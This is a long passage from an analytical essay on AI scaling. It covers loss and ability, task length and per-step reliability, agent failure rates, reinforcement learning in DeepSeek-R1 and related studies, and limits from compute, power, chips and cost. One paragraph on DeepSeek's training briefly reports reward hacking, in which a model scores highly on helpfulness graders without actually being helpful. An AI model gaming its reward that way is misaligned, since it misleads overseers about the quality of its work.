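In OpenAI's November 2026 post, Jakub Pachocki pairs losses with abilities in much larger models. These are losses on OpenAI's internal code, so they can't be compared with Du and colleagues' loss of 2.2 or with Chinchilla's loss.

| Loss of the base model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
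| Below 0.8 | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | Further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which |

A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the next token from 40% to 47%. These gains multiply over a passage, so the newer model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens $e^{15}$, or about 3 million, times the probability that the older model gives it. Ability does not rise 3-million-fold, because a program can work without matching the original token for token.

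Pachocki admits that none of these pairings was clear beforehand. He made the list afterwards, and he expects something new from 0.68 to 0.70 because new things have appeared before.

The list also does not show that lower loss caused the new abilities. OpenAI improved many things at once, and two quantities that both change over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Loss cannot be the only cause, because it changed so little between GPT-4 and the much more capable GPT-5.2.

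Pachocki's best evidence is from mathematics. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The timing suggests that the lower loss helped, but he does not say what else changed with the upgrade. A better test would be to give several base models with different losses the same later training and compare them. Du and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by holding the text and architecture fixed, but their largest model had only 32 billion parameters and they did not study later training. According to the news site PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score does not prove accuracy.

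### Why slightly better steps allow much longer tasks

A long task resembles a long answer, in that one mistake can spoil it. Suppose a model completes each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and cannot correct an error. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

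| Success rate per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score, but lets it do tasks ten times as long. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one wrong step fails the task. When failures are rare, the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of $n$ steps, where $n$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the failure rate doubles the length.

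*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress. If the failure rate per step halves at regular intervals, accuracy gains become tiny, but the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

The argument is correct, but the diminishing returns in the scaling laws still apply. If the failure rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of task a model can complete requires halving that loss, which takes about 50 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula. A developer whose compute grows fivefold each year would need about two years and five months for each doubling. METR estimates that task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Either failure rates have fallen much faster than the reducible loss, or most of the growth in task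 length has come from something other than larger pretraining runs.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the success rate per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models answered without written reasoning, the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% success rate per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

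The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. When the earlier answers contained mistakes, models, including the largest, made more mistakes of their own. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since it teaches a model to continue a text in the way the text has been going. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong.

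The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list whose numbers they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between the two models, even though one could handle lists five times as long. But adding up numbers from a dictionary is an artificial task, and the researchers note that doing better at it is necessary, but not sufficient, for completing long real-world tasks.

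### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. The paper proposes that an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent would then have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

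The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon is at higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable constant instead of two.

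However, a constant failure rate implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time horizon, found that they were four to six times shorter across the models METR tested. Ord has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents become less likely to fail in each further minute of a task.

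Ord had already pointed out another possible explanation in his first paper, that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. Averaging the two kinds gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 45, a ratio of 4.5. The agent also completes about 30% of three-hour tasks, compared with 6% if its half-life were 45 minutes on every task. The failure rate seems to decline only because most of the agent's successes at long lengths are on the easier kind of task.

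A curve of success against task length cannot show whether agents become more reliable as they work. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses repeated attempts at the same task to find out. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so one success at the two-hour task is more likely than two at the one-hour task. If the failure rate rises, the opposite is true.

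Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a declining failure rate in any model. For all five of the most capable models in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested a failure rate that rises at least some of the time. Results from the newer release were less consistent. In comparisons of runs from different batches, three of five leading models showed the same pattern, but none of the ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

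These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. They could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the matter. The runs do show that failures are not random slips. Zhao cites earlier work on the same data, which found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted for independent attempts.

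The shape of the curve matters most to people who need high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a constant failure rate, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 minutes. Zhao also cites a later analysis that fitted curves with a declining failure rate to leading models. Under those curves, the same agent's 99% horizon would be between about 30 seconds and 5.4 minutes.

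### Forecasting scores from loss

To forecast a larger model's benchmark score, a developer has to predict the model's loss and then convert it into a score. The conversion works fairly well for models trained on the same text. In Du and colleagues' three largest runs, the correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of at least 0.96 on each of the eight question sets where scores improved steadily, and of 0.83 to 0.90 on the other four.

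But those correlations were calculated from scores the researchers already had. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four late question sets. A forecaster with only those results would have predicted that scores would stay flat and missed the rise at lower loss.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability when the training data or architecture changes. Du and colleagues cite one study in which a lower loss did not always mean better learning from examples in the prompt when the pretraining text changed. Another found that models with different architectures could have the same loss but perform differently after further training. Pachocki acknowledges that, in his own figures, GPT-2's and GPT-3's losses on code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of what those models were trained on.

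Average performance across many tasks seems easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Gadre and colleagues (cited in Du and colleagues) fitted a power law between perplexity and the average error across many language tasks. But like the loss, such an average can stay on trend while an important ability appears early or late.

Long answers also magnify the effect of errors in the predicted loss. Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 0.02 per token on the right answers to a test, but the true value is 0.03. If the answers are 50 tokens long and every token must be right, the predicted score is 37% and the actual score is 22%. At 200 tokens, the predicted score is 1.8% and the actual score is 0.25%, about a seventh as high.

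Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that partial credit and larger tests can reveal progress in small models that an all-or-nothing score would hide, giving forecasters a trend to extend. These methods cannot help with the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied, because even the probability of the right option showed no trend at losses above the threshold. They also don't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test, which Pachocki says may include whatever appears at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

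## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so much of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning and the long written reasoning it encourages. Most laboratories keep their methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How a base model learns to reason at length

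DeepSeek began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. To turn it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero, the company repeated four steps:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. It wrote 16 responses to each question.
2. A program gave each response a reward, $r_i$. It compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code on test cases. It also gave credit for the correct layout, but did not judge the reasoning itself.
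3. The program compared each response with the other 15 to the same question, using the formula $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. Gradient descent made the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

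If all 16 responses have the correct layout and 4 are right, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes answers correctly.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. This was probably because responses in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were right more often, so training made those habits more common. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens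 at step 8,200.

R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and was often hard to read. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a reward for using one language. DeepSeek also wanted R1 to be helpful in general conversation, which no simple program can check, so it trained other models to score helpfulness. Too much training on those scores led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. DeepSeek therefore used the helpfulness scores only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

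*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

### Why ability can rise without a lower loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. Suppose 95% of the solutions in the pretraining data give an answer immediately and 5% work through the problem slowly, and the base model has learned those proportions. Its quick answers are right 20% of the time and its slow ones 80%, so it solves 23% of problems.

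Suppose reinforcement learning reverses the proportions of quick and slow solutions without improving either kind. The model then solves 77% of problems, but its loss on the original text gets worse. At the point where a solution turns out to be quick or slow, the average loss rises from 0.20 to 2.85, because the model now assigns high probability to slow working where people usually gave quick answers.

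Writing out the reasoning also lets the model do more computation. A network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, but a model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering can use each intermediate result in the next step. The model can't do this in the loss test, because it has to predict the next token of the existing text immediately.

### Does training create ability or draw it out?

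In the example above, the base model could already produce the better kind of solution. If reinforcement learning only uses solutions the base model can already produce, pretraining limits what it can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

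With one attempt, the trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and overtook them. The table shows one experiment, in which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
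|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Base models seem able to reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. On the same exam, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems within the allowed attempts, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

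Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no new ways of reasoning. They contrast this with *distillation*, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they plotted.

Yue and colleagues' evidence that coverage shrinks is weaker than their evidence that accuracy on a single attempt improves. The experiment in the table used each training problem about 29 times, whereas DeepSeek used each of its questions fewer than twice on average. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so some of the loss of coverage may come from repeating the same problems. On another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, they compared models trained with six different algorithms, and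 all six did slightly better than the base model when given 256 attempts per problem.

They also tried to show that the base model could already have produced the trained model's solutions, because it gave them a low perplexity. That test covered only two problems. Perplexity also averages over a whole response, so in a 1,000-token solution, one crucial token with a probability of one in a million raises it by only about 1.4%.

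Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. As in the earlier study, training usually raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

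Cheng and colleagues also sorted the responses to 240 questions by solution method. The trained Qwen model averaged 2.66 methods per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to that question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search. Training may not have invented any of these methods, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

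The BoxNet result doesn't require new methods either. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.02% to 0.1% per attempt, its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can increase or decrease coverage.

Longer reinforcement learning may extend what a model can do. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported that the model had learned solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

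For long tasks, the distinction between creating ability and drawing it out matters much less in practice. Suppose a task has 200 steps that must all go right, and training raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99.9%. The base model would complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, and the trained model 82% of the time. The base model could already do the task in principle, but it would almost never succeed. Yue and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about short problems with checkable answers, but they do not show that pretraining closely limits what a trained agent can do.

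### Curves with a ceiling

How much ability a developer can buy with more reinforcement learning is a separate question. Khatri and colleagues studied it using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

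Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after training with compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of $R_0 = 20\%$, $A = 60\%$ and $B = 1$:

| Compute, relative to $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 56% |
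| 100 | 59.6% |

The tenfold increase in compute leading up to the midpoint and the tenfold increase after it each add 16 percentage points, but the next tenfold increase adds fewer than 4. Well past the midpoint, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as $C^{-B}$. This is a power law like those in pretraining, with the ceiling in place of the irreducible loss.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. *How to scale RL*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, called their paper the first definitive one on the subject.

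The ceiling in the formula applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did training on more problems at each step. The training objective also affected the ceiling, and calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average the objective over tokens and scale the rewards, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

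The curves show that running the same recipe for longer eventually stops helping, but that better pretraining can raise the limit, so they don't show a general limit to reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues add that fitted curves predict later training better for some mixtures of training tasks and some test subjects than for others.

### Ord's estimate

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into performance. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against *inference compute*, which a trained model uses to answer. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute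 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

Ord then compares this with the hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from one such increase with inference alone would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times as much compute. It needs more partly because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, while pretraining provides a correct answer at every token.

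These early gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning began as a very small part of the training budget. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, using ten times as much reinforcement learning makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs had become equal for the company's Grok 4 by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, Ord's preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for "another jump or two" from scaling it up 10 or 100 times.

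Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points on OpenAI charts that omitted the absolute amounts of compute. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. Epoch notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, though with much less compute than OpenAI's models. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold, the same as for inference. His million-fold figure is even less certain because it combines several rough ratios, one of which draws on experiments with board games. Ord makes a strong case that reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the total budget, but his evidence for the exact return on each increase is much weaker.

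### Did progress speed up?

If reinforcement learning gave AI a large boost, capabilities should have improved faster after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this on four measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated the test as it added more data.

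| Measure | Evidence of faster progress? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

On the three measures that sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all models predicted best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

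The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers most easily. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, but progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated. Epoch cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater inference compute, because developers introduced all three at about the same time. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so two straight lines with a break between them are only one good description of the data.

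### Was it a one-time gain?

Some forecasters argue that progress sped up only while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in compute. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fivefold each year, and in one year the developer also raises reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50%. Reinforcement-learning compute grows 250-fold that year, but only fivefold the next year if the share stays the same. If ability rises with the logarithm of this compute, reinforcement learning adds less than a third as much ability in the second year as in the first.

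The arithmetic is sound, and a share that has reached 50% can double only once more. Epoch's finding of a steeper trend is consistent with the argument, because a two-year catch-up would also produce a steeper trend. If the argument is right, progress should slow afterwards. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, describes one scenario in which the faster pace is temporary and slows considerably in 2026 and 2027.

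That slowdown had not appeared in Epoch's index by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This is evidence against the idea that the faster pace would end with the catch-up, if other developers soon matched the division of compute that xAI reported in July 2025, as Ord expected. But developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, and they may still have been catching up in 2026.

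The catch-up in compute can happen only once, but the argument also leaves out ways reinforcement learning can improve afterward. Developers can find more efficient recipes and build new kinds of practice tasks. They can also start from better base models, which raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

### Does higher spending on inference explain the gains?

Ord thinks reinforcement learning may have helped mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. In his comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, training improved performance even at the same number of tokens, but the larger gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. If most progress comes from longer reasoning, further progress could become too expensive.

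Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model can cost more to run simply because it is doing more work. Suppose a human expert charges $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If a newer model completes a ten-hour task for $50, the cost is ten times higher but still only 5% of the human price. Developers could repeat this progress many times. If the newer model instead needed $500, its cost would have risen to 50% of the human price, and another doubling of that share would remove its cost advantage.

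Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 kept the cost of using AI for a task at roughly the same share of what a human would charge, with exceptions such as the results that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The distinction is useful, but Redwood illustrates it with invented data rather than measurements. A reader suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

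Both accounts may be right about different gains. AIME problems did not get longer between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7, so using 30 times as many tokens on them raised the cost relative to a human's. A longer time horizon, by contrast, means that models are completing larger tasks, which would require some of the extra spending no matter how efficient the models were.

Once a model first reaches a given ability, the cost of that ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the cost. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than on other work.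 An ability that is too expensive to use widely at first may still become affordable within a year or two, although the newest and longest tasks could remain costly.

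## Whether compute and data can keep growing

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all use the same supply of chips, so progress in each depends on how fast that supply grows. The learning explanation gives no reason to expect compute and data to keep growing, so the forecast's fourth premise, that they will, needs separate evidence. That evidence comes from construction sites, company accounts and estimates of how much text exists.

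### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI tracks most of the relevant quantities:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | About 5 times | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to late 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
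| New AI computing power sold worldwide each quarter | About 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 1.7 times | Recent years |

The leading laboratories' compute cannot grow faster than the world's for long, because they buy from the world's supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their compute grew fourfold each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise to 32% after one year, 51% after two and 82% after three. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's.

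In its own version of this calculation, Epoch AI assumed that the world's compute would triple each year, which gives the laboratories about five years. The slower figure comes from October 2026, when Epoch found that quarterly additions of compute had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch also saw some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

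The size of the newest training runs is much less certain. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 28 months earlier and used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so the compute used in the largest known run grew 25-fold, or about fourfold a year. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggested, pretraining compute grew only about threefold a year. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so nobody outside the laboratories can say whether the trend continued in 2026.

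A laboratory's total compute is a poor measure of the compute it uses to train a model, because the company also runs experiments and serves customers. The totals are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a common unit).

### Power and chips

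The first full analysis of the physical limits was Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024. It asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

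| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across many US sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays inside the computation | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

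So far, power for AI has grown faster than Epoch's central estimate assumed. Epoch thought that US data centres might have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, and that the best-supplied company might control 10 of them. OpenAI went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and has forecast internally that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI could easily miss that forecast, but meeting it would put the company about three years ahead of Epoch's estimate.

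Large sites take a long time to build. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Three larger sites should then open within a few months, the biggest with about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and bring the record for size back to its trend. A developer can avoid the wait by linking several campuses for one training run, though this is still uncommon.

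In the 2024 analysis, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps the processors supplied with data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these two, rather than the processors themselves, also limited output in 2025.

By Epoch's ratios, a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need roughly 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need at most about 5% of them. Supply can still jump sharply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's whole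 stock at the end of 2025.

Training also competes with serving customers for these chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. More efficient serving helps meet this demand. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

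### The time a run can take

A longer run gets more compute from the same chips. Training runs have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, but Epoch thinks they are unlikely to exceed a year, because a developer who waits that long misses out on better methods. Longer runs can therefore add to compute growth for only a few more years.

Time also limits the size of a training run, no matter how many chips the developer adds. Gradient descent has to finish one step before it starts the next, and signals need time to pass through the layers of the network and between chips. If a step takes at least one second, a nine-month run has at most 23 million steps. The developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves the step less and less. Epoch estimated that these delays would matter only above $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, 15 times the run it thought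 feasible by 2030.

That analysis predates large-scale reinforcement learning, which adds delays because a model writes its attempts one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a response of 65,536 tokens takes 11 minutes. If each of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had waited for one such response, the run would have lasted 79 days. Developers can reduce these delays by updating the model while long responses are still in progress, but tasks that take an agent hours or days would lengthen them.

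### What 625 times the compute would cost

If training compute grows fivefold each year, it grows $5^4 = 625$ times in four years. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean a training run of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in mid-2029. The cost of that run depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The improvement looked faster in 2025, when the world's AI compute roughly tripled while the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by 70%. That implies about 75% more compute per dollar.

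OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If it wanted 625 times as much compute four years later, its budget would have to grow as follows:

| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Yearly growth in spending | Growth over four years | OpenAI's budget in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 times | 625 times | $31 trillion |
| 30% | 3.8 times | 219 times | $11 trillion |
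| 75% | 2.9 times | 67 times | $3.3 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so one company would have to spend about a tenth of it to match the middle row. A developer could instead devote a larger share of its compute to its largest training run. Raising that share from a tenth to a half would make the run five times larger on the same budget. But a company can do this only once, and it would gain a single year of growth.

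The 2024 target looks more affordable. The Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, 20 to 40 million of them would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Four years of 30% annual improvements in performance per dollar would reduce this to between $350 billion and $700 billion, in line with Epoch's 2024 warning that scaling to this level would take hundreds of billions of dollars.

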